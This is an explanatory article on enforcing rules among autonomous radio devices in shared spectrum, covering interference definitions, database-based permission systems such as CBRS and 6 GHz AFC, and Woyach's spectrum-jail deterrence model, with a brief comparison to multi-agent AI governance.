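# Policing autonomous agents on a shared resource: lessons from radio spectrum sharing

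## Shared radio spectrum and the problem of rule-breaking

Radio spectrum is the range of electromagnetic frequencies that broadcasters, mobile phones, radars, satellites and Wi-Fi routers use to carry signals. Governments divide it into bands, which are continuous stretches of frequency, and decide who may transmit in each band, from where and at what power. Spectrum sharing means letting independently built and owned devices use the same band. Many of those devices are agents, meaning devices or programs that decide for themselves when and how to use the shared resource. Regulators who let them in need a way to keep them within the rules, and have worked on that problem for about two decades.

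### Interference, and who must put up with it

When two nearby transmitters use the same frequency at the same moment, a receiver may be unable to separate their signals, a problem called interference. A little interference is unavoidable, so regulators forbid only harmful interference, which degrades another's radio service beyond what the rules allow. *Radio Interference*, a background page from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use between countries, gives the treaty definition. Under that definition, interference is harmful if it endangers the functioning of navigation or other safety services, or if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts other services operating within the regulations.

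Neither threshold is defined numerically. Tenhula and Frank (2025), in *The Untold History of “Harmful Interference”*, traced the definition to a 1947 conference in Atlantic City and found that US regulators adopted it with little if any deliberation. Critics often call the definition vague, while some regulators and scholars defend its flexibility. In 2014 an advisory council to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial and private radio use in the United States, called the judgement "technically complex and highly subjective". This makes enforcement difficult, since an operator accused of causing harm can dispute whether there was any harm in the legal sense.

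The rules also rank users. An incumbent, which engineers call a "primary user", has prior, protected rights to the band. A secondary user is a newcomer who may use the band only if incumbents stay protected. CommLawBlog's *Finding the Harm in Harmful Interference* (2009) describes how US rules further rank secondary users. Services with formal secondary status must not harm incumbents and must accept harm from them. Unlicensed devices, such as Wi-Fi routers, must not harm anyone ranked above them and must accept interference from everyone.

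Spectrum is a common resource that is prone to overuse. NTIA, the US agency that manages the federal government's own frequencies, notes that use is free once the equipment is paid for, so users save nothing by limiting their use. Peha, in *Sharing Spectrum through Spectrum Policy Reform and Cognitive Radio*, gives an example from the 1990s, when the FCC opened an unlicensed band on condition that devices listen before they transmit. Peha and a co-author used game theory to show that a device could sometimes improve its own performance by transmitting for longer than it needed to, and that a neighbouring device's best response was to transmit for considerably longer still. Service in the band can therefore collapse even when every device follows the listening rule.

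Spectrum differs from a textbook commons such as a fishery because using it does not deplete it. When one user stops transmitting, another can use the frequency at once, whereas overfishing shrinks the breeding stock and the loss persists after the fishing stops. A regulator can therefore tolerate some violations that a fishery manager could not, provided someone stops them quickly. A message destroyed by interference is still lost, which matters a great deal if it was a distress call. Idle time is also lost for good, so rules that needlessly keep newcomers out waste capacity. Because interference leaves nothing behind to inspect, anyone who wants to prove it has to record it as it happens.

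### From exclusive licences to sharing

For most of the twentieth century, regulators limited the policing problem by keeping users apart. Each licence holder got a private block of frequency and territory, with empty margins around it because signals bounce off buildings and spill into neighbouring frequencies. Woyach (2013), in *Building trust into light-handed regulations for cognitive radio*, points out that this made enforcement easy, since only one network belonged in each block and disputes between networks were rare. When someone complained, the FCC sent out a van with a directional antenna, then issued a cease-and-desist letter or a fine. This could take anywhere from days to years, which was fast enough for occasional disputes.

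Licensing wastes spectrum because a licence holder needs enough for the busiest hour, and much of it sits idle for the rest of the day. Woyach cites an estimate, now more than a decade old, that only about 5% of usable spectrum is in use at any given place and time. Regulators had run out of blocks to hand out even though most of the spectrum was idle. Woyach describes an allocation in the 700 MHz band, which sold at auction in 2008 for about $20 billion, as the last one available.

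One response was to make exclusive licences more flexible and let markets allocate them. *Institutional Diversity in Spectrum Sharing* (Murtazashvili, Palida and Weiss, 2025) describes US policy as having moved that way over recent decades, and argues for comparing exclusive rights with shared arrangements instead of presuming that exclusive rights are better. A market can move a block of spectrum to whoever values it most, but the new owner may still leave it idle at night.

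The other response was to let newcomers transmit in the gaps. This depended on cognitive radios, which sense their surroundings and adjust their transmissions to them. The FCC legalized this kind of sharing in vacant television channels in 2008 and approved the first commercial device in 2012. In *Cognitive Radio*, an August 2026 talk on the lessons of that period, Ghosh (2026) called sharing "no longer optional" because every application needs more spectrum and more bands are contested.

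### Why a test before sale is not enough

Regulators applied an old tool to the new problem: certification, which means testing a radio before anyone may sell it. Companies may generally market or import radio devices in the United States only after an authorisation procedure (FCC, 2021). In the stricter form, the manufacturer submits test data on a sample, and the approval then covers every identical unit (FCC rules, 2015). A change to the design may require a fresh approval, according to the FCC's *Approval Guide*. Regulators put so much weight on this stage because, as Peha explains, once unlicensed devices are in people's homes, it is hard to tell that one of them is breaking the rules and harder to tell which one.

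Certification works well for a radio with a fixed frequency and a fixed maximum power, because an engineer can measure both in a laboratory and the results hold wherever the radio is used. The results for an adaptive radio depend on where it was tested. Peha argues that the more a radio changes its behaviour in response to neighbours, location and other conditions, the harder it is to test that behaviour exhaustively, and the greater the risk of an undetected fault. An owner can also use software to change what the radio does after it has been certified. Peha sees a limiter as a promising remedy for that problem. This component blocks forbidden transmissions and cannot be altered by ordinary software downloads, so the regulator can test it and worry less about the rest of the radio.

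Even this approach fails for radios that decide as a group. In Woyach's example, which comes from the television bands, a single sensor may sit in the shadow of a building and miss a broadcast that nearby receivers are picking up. To guard against this, the FCC required any device relying on its own sensing to detect signals as weak as −114 dBm, about four millionths of a billionth of a watt. Ghosh calls that threshold unrealistically low and says it leads to false alarms, and Woyach reports that it left almost none of the vacant channels usable. A network of sensors that pool their readings can do much better, since they are unlikely to all be in shadow. But if every sensor happens to be behind the same building, the network will treat the channel as free and transmit over the broadcast. No laboratory test can rule this out, because it depends on where the owner puts the devices after buying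 them.

The same reliance on worst cases rules out harmless uses. Woyach imagines an operator who builds a network underground, inside metal shielding, directly beneath a television tower. The network would disturb nobody but would be illegal, because the regulator cannot be sure the equipment will stay underground.

Chapin and Lehr proposed a compromise in which approval expires. Their radio switches off specified features unless it receives a cryptographically signed extension before its lease runs out, so a regulator could approve a novel design without committing to it permanently. The lease limits how long a mistake can last, but someone still has to notice the mistake and trace it to the right device.

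### Rule, detection, attribution, sanction

Any scheme for policing a shared resource has four steps: setting a rule, detecting a breach, establishing which agent caused it, and imposing a sanction. The third step, called attribution, is much harder in a shared band than it was under exclusive licences, where a signal from anyone but the licensee was immediately suspect. In a shared band, several radios may be transmitting lawfully when the harm occurs, and the harm may come from all of them together.

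In *Toward Automated Enforcement of Radio Interference*, Bustamante, Das and colleagues divide the work that follows a breach a little differently, into detection, forensics, adjudication and settlement. Forensics and adjudication together cover attribution. Investigators collect the time, place and characteristics of the signal, then compare them with the sharing agreement to decide who is liable. The settlement need not involve money, since a regulator can also impose an in-kind sanction, under which the offender loses use of the resource.

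Bustamante and colleagues classify interference by cause, which shows how much of it has nothing to do with cheating. Some interference happens even though everyone is honestly trying to comply. Some comes from faulty hardware or software, or from badly designed rules that all parties are obeying. Only the remaining group involves rogue actors who make no attempt to comply. The researchers expect automated enforcement to work best on honest accidents, where nobody is hiding, and worst on rogues, who will try to evade detection. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on punishment, because the agents it most needs to deter are also the hardest to catch.

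Regulators can act before or after a violation. Advance ("ex ante") enforcement allows an agent to operate only when and where it has clearance. After-the-fact ("ex post") enforcement means detecting a violation, finding who did it and punishing them. Certification and the century-old tables that assign each band to particular services are both ex ante measures. Real systems combine the two approaches, and Bustamante and colleagues argue that the balance depends on their relative cost.

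Advance measures can block a lot of use that would have caused no harm. To protect one satellite ground station in Maryland, NTIA drew an exclusion zone with a radius of 126 kilometres, an area of roughly 50,000 square kilometres that includes Washington, Baltimore and Richmond. A fixed zone has to be that large because it must cover the worst combination of newcomers and conditions, even if that combination is rare. After-the-fact enforcement avoids this waste, but it lets some harm happen first, and it depends on detecting violations and identifying who caused them. Sending out a van to locate the transmitter and then issuing a cease-and-desist letter is far too slow for radios that change frequency from one minute to the next.

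### When cheating stops paying

Punishment deters an agent that weighs costs against benefits if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

catch probability × sanction ≥ gain from cheating

The catch probability is the chance that the regulator detects a violation and traces it to the violator. Suppose a secondary user can gain 10 minutes of airtime by transmitting over an incumbent, and the regulator catches one such violation in five. A 50-minute ban then just offsets the expected gain, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the regulator catches only one in fifty, the ban must be 500 minutes.

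Heavy sanctions are a poor substitute for good detection because they also fall on the innocent. The wrongful conviction rate is the chance that an agent keeping the rules is punished. If it is 1%, honest users face an expected penalty too, so deterrence depends on the difference between this rate and the probability of catching a cheat. If cheats are caught 20% of the time, the ban needed to deter them rises only from 50 to about 53 minutes. If they are caught 2% of the time, it doubles from 500 to 1,000 minutes, and an honest user loses an average of 10 minutes per opportunity, the same amount a cheat stands to gain.

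The condition assumes a calculating agent. Woyach concedes that this is generally a poor assumption about people but thinks it a reasonable starting point for radios, whose designers presumably build them to get the best service they can. Deterrence is still difficult when an incumbent hardly ever transmits. A secondary user who never checks for the incumbent avoids the constant burden of checking and risks punishment only on the rare occasions when the incumbent is there, so only a very high sanction would deter it. Woyach concludes that regulators must set a minimum level of activity below which an incumbent loses its guarantee of protection.

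### Who should do the policing

Researchers working on systems of many AI agents face the same four steps, because those agents also come from different developers and act on services that none of their owners controls. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call for shared technical systems that attribute actions to agents or their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. They doubt that certification will be enough, since some properties of an agent may be impossible to verify and users may modify agents themselves. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) treats tracing a harmful agent to its owner as a distinct research problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes traceable identity and multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing agents, but acknowledges that practice around multi-agent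 systems is still immature. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* addresses sanctions in the last of its five areas for action, which proposes liability and insurance as incentives. The other four are agent identification, evaluation, monitoring and incident reporting.

In radio, there are three main positions on who should carry out these steps. Supporters of advance permission want each newcomer to consult a central database of protected users before transmitting. Others would let radios find unused spectrum themselves and have the regulator punish those that cause harm, for instance with a spectrum jail, which bars a convicted radio from all its frequencies for a time. The third position is peer punishment, in which other users of the band impose the sanctions, at some loss to themselves, without a central authority.

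Incumbents often distrust all three. Much of their equipment was built to work alone in its band, and they suffer the harm if a newcomer's radio senses its surroundings incorrectly. Their objections matter because, as Woyach observes, regulators treat the protection of current users as a hard constraint, sometimes because the service is vital to public safety and sometimes because it has a strong lobby. Ghosh advises anyone designing a network now to prepare for when today's entrant becomes the incumbent.

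## The case for asking a central database first

Supporters of advance permission argue that it reduces the need for attribution, the hardest of the four enforcement steps. If a device cannot transmit until a database has cleared it, many violations never happen, and nobody has to trace them. A regulator can also change the rules for every device by updating the database.

An FCC reversal illustrates the first advantage. In 2010 Motorola wanted vehicle-mounted devices to use vacant television channels at up to 4 watts, forty times the limit for portable devices. The FCC refused, partly because a moving transmitter of that power could cause interference far away and would be very hard to identify. But in 2020 it authorised mobile devices at 16 watts. Motorola's devices could also have consulted a database, but the newer rules go further, as the FCC explained in *Unlicensed White Space Device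 Operations in the Television Bands* (2023). A device may roam an area only if the database has cleared a channel across the whole area and at least half the channels there are vacant. A moving 16-watt transmitter is no easier to trace than a 4-watt one, but these checks should make tracing far less necessary.

The second advantage settled a dispute over portable devices in the 6 GHz band. The FCC had proposed letting each device calculate for itself where it could transmit, and manufacturers including Apple and Broadcom supported the idea. In January 2026 the FCC decided to allow only central systems, and explained why in *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2026). A central system goes through laboratory tests and a public trial in which anyone can check its answers for particular locations. If devices did their own calculations, someone would have to test every model. Correcting mistakes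 would also be harder. The FCC can tell a few approved systems to enlarge a protected zone or drop a device, but a device working alone might not be in regular contact with anyone who could relay the instruction. AT&T and several electric utilities, which already used the band, had argued for the central design.

A central system can also add up the signals of many devices that are individually harmless and limit them before the total becomes harmful. Punishment works badly in that case because there is no single offender.

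### Vacant television channels

White space means television channels that no broadcaster is using in a particular place. Rural internet providers use it to reach homes, schools and libraries. Private companies approved by the FCC run the databases that tell devices which channels are free.

The *White space database* rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, list what a database must hold. Much of this information comes from the FCC's own licence records, such as each television station's coordinates, power, antenna height and channel. Cable companies also register the sites where they pick up broadcasts, hospitals register patient monitors that use channel 37, and licensed wireless microphone users register their locations, channels and hours. The owner of a fixed white space device must register its position, antenna height and serial number, and a contact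 person's name and telephone number. If the database fails to prevent interference, an investigator can start with these details.

A device normally sends the database its location and its FCC identifier, a code showing that its model has passed certification. The database checks the identifier and then looks for channels on which the device would be far enough from every protected user. For television, this means staying outside each station's protected area by a distance that depends on the device's power and antenna height. The database returns a list of available channels with the maximum power for each, including any changes scheduled over the next 48 hours. The device chooses from this list, but the database does not coordinate devices with one another, so two neighbours may pick the same channel.

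How often a device should check has been harder to settle. Television stations rarely change, and the FCC sends database operators new licence data only once each weekday, so a daily check was enough to protect the stations. But news crews with wireless microphones may need a channel immediately, so in 2015 the FCC required databases to push a notice to nearby devices whenever a licensed microphone user registered. Google objected that a device would have to poll constantly or keep a connection open, which would drain its battery. The broadcasters' association, NAB, objected that firewalls might block the notices. By late 2016 no manufacturer had certified equipment that could comply, according to the FCC's *Amendment of Part 15 of the Commission's Rules for Unlicensed Operations* (2022). The FCC repeatedly waived the requirement and dropped it in 2022, before it had taken effect.

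Most devices in the television channels must now check the database every hour, and must stop transmitting if 120 minutes pass without a successful check. Narrowband devices, such as small battery-powered sensors, transmit for no more than about 36 seconds an hour. The FCC lets them check once every 24 hours, because checking hourly would use 24 times as much battery power as checking daily.

Switching off a white space device therefore means refusing it a channel the next time it checks the database. Database operators must refuse uncertified models, and the FCC can order them in writing to delete an entry. Microphone users can also clear a channel by registering it. Databases have ten minutes to share the registration with one another, and a device that checks hourly may have done so just before the update arrived, so clearing the channel can take about 70 minutes even when every connection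 works.

### The 3.5 GHz band and the Navy's radar

Navy radar is the most difficult incumbent to protect in the US 3.5 GHz band (3,550 to 3,700 MHz), because ships move and the military does not want their locations in a commercial database. The rules for sharing this band, in the eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), create three tiers of users. The service is usually called CBRS.

The top tier consists of incumbents, including federal radar and certain satellite ground stations. The second tier consists of users with priority access licences, each covering a 10 MHz channel in one county for ten years. The FCC holds an auction if several applicants want the same licences. The bottom tier, general authorised access, is open to almost anyone with certified equipment. Its users may occupy priority channels that the licence holders are not using, but they must protect both higher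 tiers from interference and have no protection from one another.

A Spectrum Access System (SAS) assigns frequencies and power limits to the base stations in the two lower tiers. Private, FCC-approved administrators run these systems. In 2023 there were five, managing hundreds of thousands of devices, according to the FCC. A SAS needs much more information than a white space database. Each base station must report its position to within 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically, along with its antenna height, serial number and contact details. High-power stations need a professional installer and must also report the direction, tilt and beam width of their antennas. If registered details change, the station generally has 60 seconds to update them. The administrators exchange data with one another and copy the FCC's licence records at least once a day.

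With this information, a SAS can control combined interference. To protect a satellite ground station, it adds up the predicted signals from all base stations on the same frequency within 150 kilometres. The total at the receiver must stay below −129 dBm per megahertz, about a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt.

Ships need a different method. The rules prohibit a SAS from storing information about ships' movements. They also prohibit it from connecting to military databases, except where the rules require it. Private companies instead run networks of coastal sensors, officially called an environmental sensing capability, that alert the SAS when they detect radar. The sensors cover zones called dynamic protection areas. As the FCC explained in *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026), detecting radar activates an area and gives federal users priority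 there. If the sensors cannot determine whether radar is present, they must activate the area anyway.

Until the FCC had approved sensors and a SAS was using them, the rules kept base stations out of fixed exclusion zones along the coast. These zones then became protection zones, where stations may operate with permission. Under section 96.15 of title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations, within 300 seconds of receiving a report that radar is present, the SAS must confirm that each affected station has suspended operation or moved to an unoccupied frequency.

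The SAS can order a station to stop, and the FCC can send enforcement instructions through the SAS administrators. The president can also use emergency powers to order stations to shut down, and the administrators must then pass on the order as soon as technically possible.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a port operator installs a high-power base station near a naval harbour and wants to use it in the bottom tier. The installer measures the station's position and the direction of its antenna. The station authenticates itself and opens a secure session with a SAS, then sends a registration request. Nokia's *cbsd registration request parameters*, part of an equipment manual, lists the request's contents, which include a user ID, the FCC identifier, the serial number and the station's power category. The SAS checks the identifier against the FCC's list of certified equipment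 and rejects the station if the identifier is not listed.

The station then requests a frequency. The SAS rules out channels that priority licence holders are using nearby, calculates the effect on satellite ground stations and checks whether the local protection area is active. If 3,620 to 3,630 MHz is free at the power requested, the SAS grants the station that channel. Google Cloud's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service Device overview* calls these grants short-term leases and notes that the station initiates all the required communication. The port's phones and tablets never contact the SAS and may transmit only after decoding an authorisation signal from the base station.

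A ship now arrives and turns on its radar. The 300 seconds begin when the sensor network reports the signal. The SAS works out which stations are affected and whether other frequencies are available to them, then orders the port's station to change frequency or stop transmitting. The station has 60 seconds to comply, and each phone or tablet has 10 seconds after receiving the station's instruction. If the station uses its full minute, the SAS has at most 240 seconds to reach a decision and deliver it. Those 240 seconds include the wait for the station to contact the SAS, so stations need to check in often.

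The radar may still pick up interference for a few minutes. But nobody has to work out which station caused it, because the SAS moves or suspends every station that might have.

### Fixed links and moving devices at 6 GHz

The main incumbents in the 6 GHz band, from 5.925 to 7.125 GHz, are microwave links between fixed points. They carry telephone traffic, coordinate trains, and help control pipelines and electric grids. In August 2025, FCC databases listed about 48,000 call signs for these links in the two parts of the band that use central coordination, according to the background section of the FCC's *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2026). Because the links don't move, licence records can supply most of the information a database needs.

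The FCC requires a device to get permission only if its signal is strong enough to pose a serious risk of interference. Low-power indoor routers and very-low-power portable devices may transmit without consulting a database. Standard-power access points, which can operate outdoors at fixed locations, need clearance from an automated frequency coordination (AFC) system.

An AFC system reads the licence records and calculates an exclusion zone around each microwave receiver, where access points may not use that receiver's frequency. The boundary depends on how strong an access point's signal would be at the receiver. Regulators set the limit at 6 decibels below the receiver's background noise, or about a quarter of the noise power. Up to 30 metres, the calculation assumes an unobstructed path. From 30 metres to a kilometre, it uses a model that accounts for buildings and terrain where data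 exist. Beyond that, it combines a terrain model with an allowance for obstacles such as buildings and trees. The system then tells each access point which frequencies it may use and at what power.

Geofenced variable power devices, authorised in January 2026, can move, and Apple and Meta expect most of them to be wearables such as smartwatches and augmented-reality glasses. Asking the database for permission each time they moved would drain their batteries and reveal their owners' movements. Under the approach the FCC considers most likely, the device downloads the exclusion zones for a large area and compares them with its own position. Because positioning is imprecise, it must calculate an uncertainty region around its estimated location. Once any part of that region enters a zone where its current frequency is prohibited, the device has one second to change frequency or stop transmitting.

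In exchange for accepting this control, the devices may transmit at up to about 250 milliwatts, ten times the limit for very-low-power devices that need no permission. The FCC reasoned that higher power need not cause more interference, because the exclusion zones grow as power increases. It also wanted to give manufacturers a reason to pay for the new hardware and software, after they complained that the smaller increase originally proposed would not justify the cost.

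The geofencing system must refresh its licence data, and each device must fetch an update, at least once a day. The FCC can order the system's operator to redraw a zone, stop use of a frequency in an area or exclude particular devices. The order may take a day or more to reach a device, because one that misses its daily update is allowed to keep transmitting until 11:59 p.m. the following day. The FCC removed the same grace period for narrowband white space devices in 2023 to give microphone users more certainty. The delay matters less for microwave links, which seldom change, but it is a weakness when a faulty device needs to be stopped quickly.

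### Permission with an audit trail

An operator that loses permission may want to know which rule and which data led to the decision. *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri, September 2026) proposes software called SPECTRA-GOV that would record both automatically. It would link a registry of protected incumbents to a national licensing system that issues time-limited authorisation tokens, and then to an enforcement system that can suspend those tokens.

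For each incumbent, the software estimates the signal arriving from every operator whose frequencies overlap with the incumbent's. It then applies this test:

total estimated interference ≤ incumbent's limit − safety margin

If the total is too high, the software suspends the largest contributor, then the next largest, until the remaining total is within the limit. Suppose the limit after the safety margin is 10 units and three operators contribute 7, 4 and 2. The total is 13, so the software suspends the first operator and leaves the others running. It records each operator's contribution and whether that operator would have complied on its own. The suspended operator would have, because 7 is below 10, so it might reasonably complain that the rule is unfair. Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri acknowledge that they have not shown the rule to be fair, optimal or resistant to strategic behaviour.

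Their evaluation is a simulation that mostly measures the licensing layer. They ran 10,000 scenarios in each of seven classes, using five reference incumbents with interference limits chosen for the test. Interference to incumbents stayed within those limits in 99.47% of scenarios with strong frequency overlap. The figure fell to 90% when the researchers deliberately placed a transmitter within about 2 kilometres of an incumbent and had it cover the incumbent's whole band.

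A separate comparison of 2,000 strong-overlap scenarios measured how much access operators lose when incumbents are protected. Suspending the largest contributors to interference protected incumbents every time and allowed 89.43% of operators to transmit. A cruder rule that admits or refuses everyone together allowed 99.53% to transmit and protected incumbents 99.91% of the time. Static licensing gave full protection but admitted only about half the operators. A conventional SAS with the same selective suspension rule performed identically to SPECTRA-GOV, so what SPECTRA-GOV adds is the audit trail and its link to the rules.

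With 500 operators, the software took an average of 1.7 milliseconds to detect a violation and decide on a suspension. That excludes the time to contact a real device, which takes up much of the 300 seconds allowed in CBRS. The calculation also assumes that each operator's position and power are correct. An audit can show that the software applied a rule correctly, but it cannot reveal that the location it used was false.

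### What supporters concede

Companies that want to use white space accept the need for a database but complain that its margins are too conservative. The required distance from a television station's protected area is set with little regard for terrain, so it may be the same even where a hill would block the signal. The companies asked the FCC to allow a model that examines the terrain along each path. The FCC declined in 2023, noting that nobody had submitted an analysis showing how much spectrum this would free. Broadcasters feared interference, and the cost of new software would have fallen on a system with one active database operator and fewer than 300 registered fixed devices.

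The newer systems are based on similarly cautious assumptions. A geofencing system must assume that every device is 10 metres above the ground, even though many will be worn on the wrist or face. In CBRS, an area without working sensors is treated as occupied by radar, so a power cut can force base stations off the air when no ship is nearby.

Advance permission also depends on accurate records. In 2018 NAB complained that a newly approved white space database, run by the British company Nominet, contained numerous errors. According to the FCC's later account, Nominet blamed difficulties importing data from the FCC's new licensing system and said it had corrected the procedure immediately. A database that follows every rule can still approve a harmful transmission if an entry is wrong or a registration is false. CBRS rules require base station information to be true and complete, but a SAS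 that receives the wrong antenna direction will miscalculate the station's interference.

Devices that rely on a database are also slow to use brief openings. If a theatre registers a channel for three hours, white space devices must avoid it for three hours, even if the microphones are off during the interval. More frequent updates would help only if someone reported the gap, and they would require more requests to the database. When the FCC considered checks every 20 minutes, Google pointed out that each device would make 72 requests a day instead of one. Google suggested limiting frequent checks to two channels reserved for urgent microphone use. The FCC chose hourly checks on all television channels for most devices, or 24 requests a day.

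Television news crews present the same problem at 6 GHz. They use two parts of the band, often at short notice, to send pictures from trucks and portable cameras. Without current information on their locations, a geofencing system would have to protect their receiving sites in every direction, at all times and across both parts of the band. NAB argued that reporting each crew's location and frequency would burden and delay newsgathering, and the manufacturers had not explained how a reporting system would work. The FCC therefore postponed a decision on those frequencies. For now, geofenced devices must stay out of all 350 MHz everywhere, even where no crew is working.

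## The case for free access backed by a regulator's punishments

Supporters of free access would let radios look without asking anyone for idle frequencies, such as those the news crews leave unused at 6 GHz. The regulator would punish any radio that interfered.

The punishment they have studied most closely is the spectrum jail. *Crime and Punishment for Cognitive Radios* (Woyach, Sahai and colleagues, 2008) models the incentive to cheat and the enforcement needed to remove it. *A technical framework for light-handed regulation of cognitive radios* (Sahai, Woyach and colleagues, 2009) reduces certification to two requirements: a radio must carry an identity fingerprint in its signal and obey commands to go to jail. Woyach's 2013 thesis works out the mathematics at length. A later paper, *Fundamental limits on ex-post enforcement and implications for spectrum rights*, builds on the jail model.

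The jail scheme is attractive because the regulator no longer has to test how a radio finds idle frequencies. A radio might work out which directions contain no incumbents and beam its signal only in those directions. When Woyach was writing, this was illegal in the television bands because no test before sale could show that the radio would always get the directions right. Under the jail scheme, the same certificate would cover that radio, a network of pooled sensors, or a method not yet invented. Woyach wants to shorten the time from design to market, which was about 25 years for mobile phone networks.

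Woyach takes the basic idea from a game-theory result by Etkin and colleagues. Two networks that can interfere with each other equally will share a band fairly, because each can retaliate. If only one can interfere with the other, the stronger network transmits and the weaker one stays silent. Many incumbents are in the weaker position, so Woyach proposes to make newcomers artificially vulnerable by requiring every radio to have a switch that lets the regulator turn it off.

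### How the jail works

Woyach's basic model has one incumbent, one secondary user and a regulator, and divides time into slots. An honest secondary user spends part of each slot checking for the incumbent, then transmits for the rest if the band is idle. A cheat skips the check and transmits regardless. If the cheat's signal collides with the incumbent's, the regulator may detect the interference, trace it and send the cheat to jail. An honest user may also go to jail if the regulator blames it for noise or for another radio's signal.

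| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ptx | Chance that the incumbent is transmitting in a given slot |
| Pcatch | Catch probability when a cheat collides with the incumbent |
| Pwrong | Wrongful conviction rate for an honest radio, in slots when the incumbent is transmitting |
| Ppen | Chance that a jailed radio stays in jail for another slot |
| CDS | Share of a slot that an honest radio spends checking for the incumbent |
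| β | Capacity of the radio's home band, where the shared band has a capacity of 1 |

The mean sentence is 1/(1 − Ppen) slots, or 10 slots when Ppen is 0.9. Woyach makes the length random to simplify the algebra. A real regulator would use a fixed length, and the long-run averages would be the same.

In this model, a radio tries to send as much data as possible over the long run. Woyach proves that it does best either by cheating at every opportunity or by never cheating, so the regulator doesn't have to plan for radios that cheat only some of the time.

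### Why every radio needs a home band

A radio that can use only the shared band may be impossible to deter. Woyach shows that a long enough sentence exists only if

Pwrong / Pcatch < (1 − Ptx) × (1 − CDS)

The right-hand side is the share of time in which an honest radio can transmit. If the catch probability is 0.8 and the wrongful conviction rate is 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.125. When the incumbent is active 90% of the time, an honest radio can transmit at most 10% of the time, and no sentence will deter it from cheating because it gains so little from honesty and goes to jail by mistake so often.

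Woyach's solution is a home band, where the radio can transmit without checking for an incumbent. This band could be unlicensed or licensed to the radio's owner. The shared band then provides extra capacity. Jail bars the radio from both bands, so a radio that cheats risks losing service it already had. A radio that commits to staying in its home band faces no risk of jail.

This gives the regulator a simple target. A radio that stays at home sends β messages per slot, while a cheat sends 1 + β when free and nothing in jail. Cheating stops paying once jail brings the cheat's average below β. If the two bands have equal capacity, the cheat must spend more than half its time in jail. The general condition is

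Ppen > 1 − Ptx × Pcatch × β

or a mean sentence longer than 1/(Ptx × Pcatch × β) slots. With an incumbent active 10% of the time, a catch probability of 0.9 and bands of equal capacity, the sentence must be just over 11 slots.

This condition does not depend on CDS or Pwrong, so the regulator can set the sentence when it certifies the radio, without knowing how good the radio's sensors are. If the sensors are poor, the radio's best option is to stay in its home band. The incumbent is safe whether the sensors are good or poor.

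The sentence must be longer when the incumbent transmits less often. It rises to 111 slots if the incumbent transmits 1% of the time, and to more than 1,100 if it transmits 0.1% of the time. No finite sentence is long enough for every level of activity, so the regulator has to set a minimum level to protect, PtxMin.

Emergency services, which are silent most of the time, could not accept losing protection below that level. If a service can wait a few seconds or minutes to get its messages through, Woyach thinks the problem may resolve itself, because secondary users will notice that the band has become busy and leave. A service that cannot wait could broadcast a beacon that sends all secondary users to their home bands until the emergency ends. If a beacon is impossible, the regulator must give the service its own band and accept the wasted spectrum.

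### A simplified example

The following example uses invented numbers and a variant of Woyach's model. The variant counts wrongful convictions in every slot without interference, whereas Woyach counts them only while the incumbent is transmitting. It also calculates the sentence needed to keep one particular radio honest. Woyach's formula gives longer sentences because it has to work for any radio, however poor its sensors.

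The home band yields 1 unit of data per slot and the shared band yields up to 1 more. An honest radio manages to use 90% of the slots that the incumbent leaves idle, and a cheat uses every slot. The regulator catches a cheat in half of the slots in which it interferes. In every other slot, any radio has a 1% chance of a wrongful conviction. If a free radio's chance of conviction per slot is q and the mean sentence is L slots, the radio is free for this share of the time:

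1 / (1 + qL)

Suppose the incumbent is active 20% of the time. When not serving a sentence, an honest radio gets 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72 units per slot and a cheat gets 2. The honest radio is convicted in 1% of these slots and the cheat in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 10.8%. A sentence of about 1.7 slots is enough to bring the cheat's average down to the honest radio's, and the honest radio spends less than 2% of its time serving sentences.

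| Incumbent active | Cheat's conviction rate per slot | Mean sentence needed | Honest radio's time in jail | Honest radio's average yield per slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 1.7 slots | 1.7% | 1.69 |
| 0.5% | 1.25% | 29 slots | 22% | 1.47 |
| 0.2% | 1.10% | 121 slots | 55% | 0.86 |

At 0.5% activity, a cheat interferes so rarely that it is convicted barely more often than an honest radio. The punishment has to be long for that small difference to deter cheating, and honest radios receive it almost as often as cheats do.

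When the incumbent uses the band 0.2% of the time, an honest radio that shares it averages 0.86 units, less than the 1 unit it could get by staying at home. No length of punishment makes honest sharing the best choice, because cheating is best below about 91 slots and staying at home is best above that. The regulator can therefore protect this incumbent only by keeping other radios out of a band that is idle 99.8% of the time.

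If the wrongful conviction rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, a sentence of about 57 slots would deter cheating at 0.2% activity, and honest radios would lose only about 5% of their time.

### Wrongful convictions and wasted spectrum

Woyach concludes that whether incumbents can rely on newcomers not to cheat depends on catching cheats, while how much idle spectrum honest newcomers can use depends on not convicting the innocent.

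The thesis's formulas show that an honest radio's time in jail can vary widely with Pwrong, even when the sentence and the guarantee to the incumbent stay the same. With the 11-slot sentence from above and an incumbent that is active 60% of the time, an honest radio in the shared band spends 40% of its time in jail if Pwrong is 0.1, and would do better to stay out of that band. The share falls to about 6% if Pwrong is 0.01, and to less than 1% if Pwrong is 0.001.

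Woyach suggests that regulators could therefore start with a crude system, such as jailing every cognitive radio in the area whenever anyone detects interference. This would catch nearly all the culprits, along with many innocent radios. Better identification would later reduce the number of innocent radios jailed, without any change to the sentence. Woyach proves that as both Pwrong and the cost of checking approach zero, cheating disappears and honest radios fill all the idle spectrum, even around incumbents that fall below the protected minimum.

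This plan is weakest in its first stage. Incumbents would get their protection at once, but a crude system could convict honest newcomers so often that sharing wasn't worth the trouble. Manufacturers would then have little reason to build the radios, and the regulator would have few cases to learn from about how to identify culprits. False accusations by incumbents would also raise the wrongful conviction rate.

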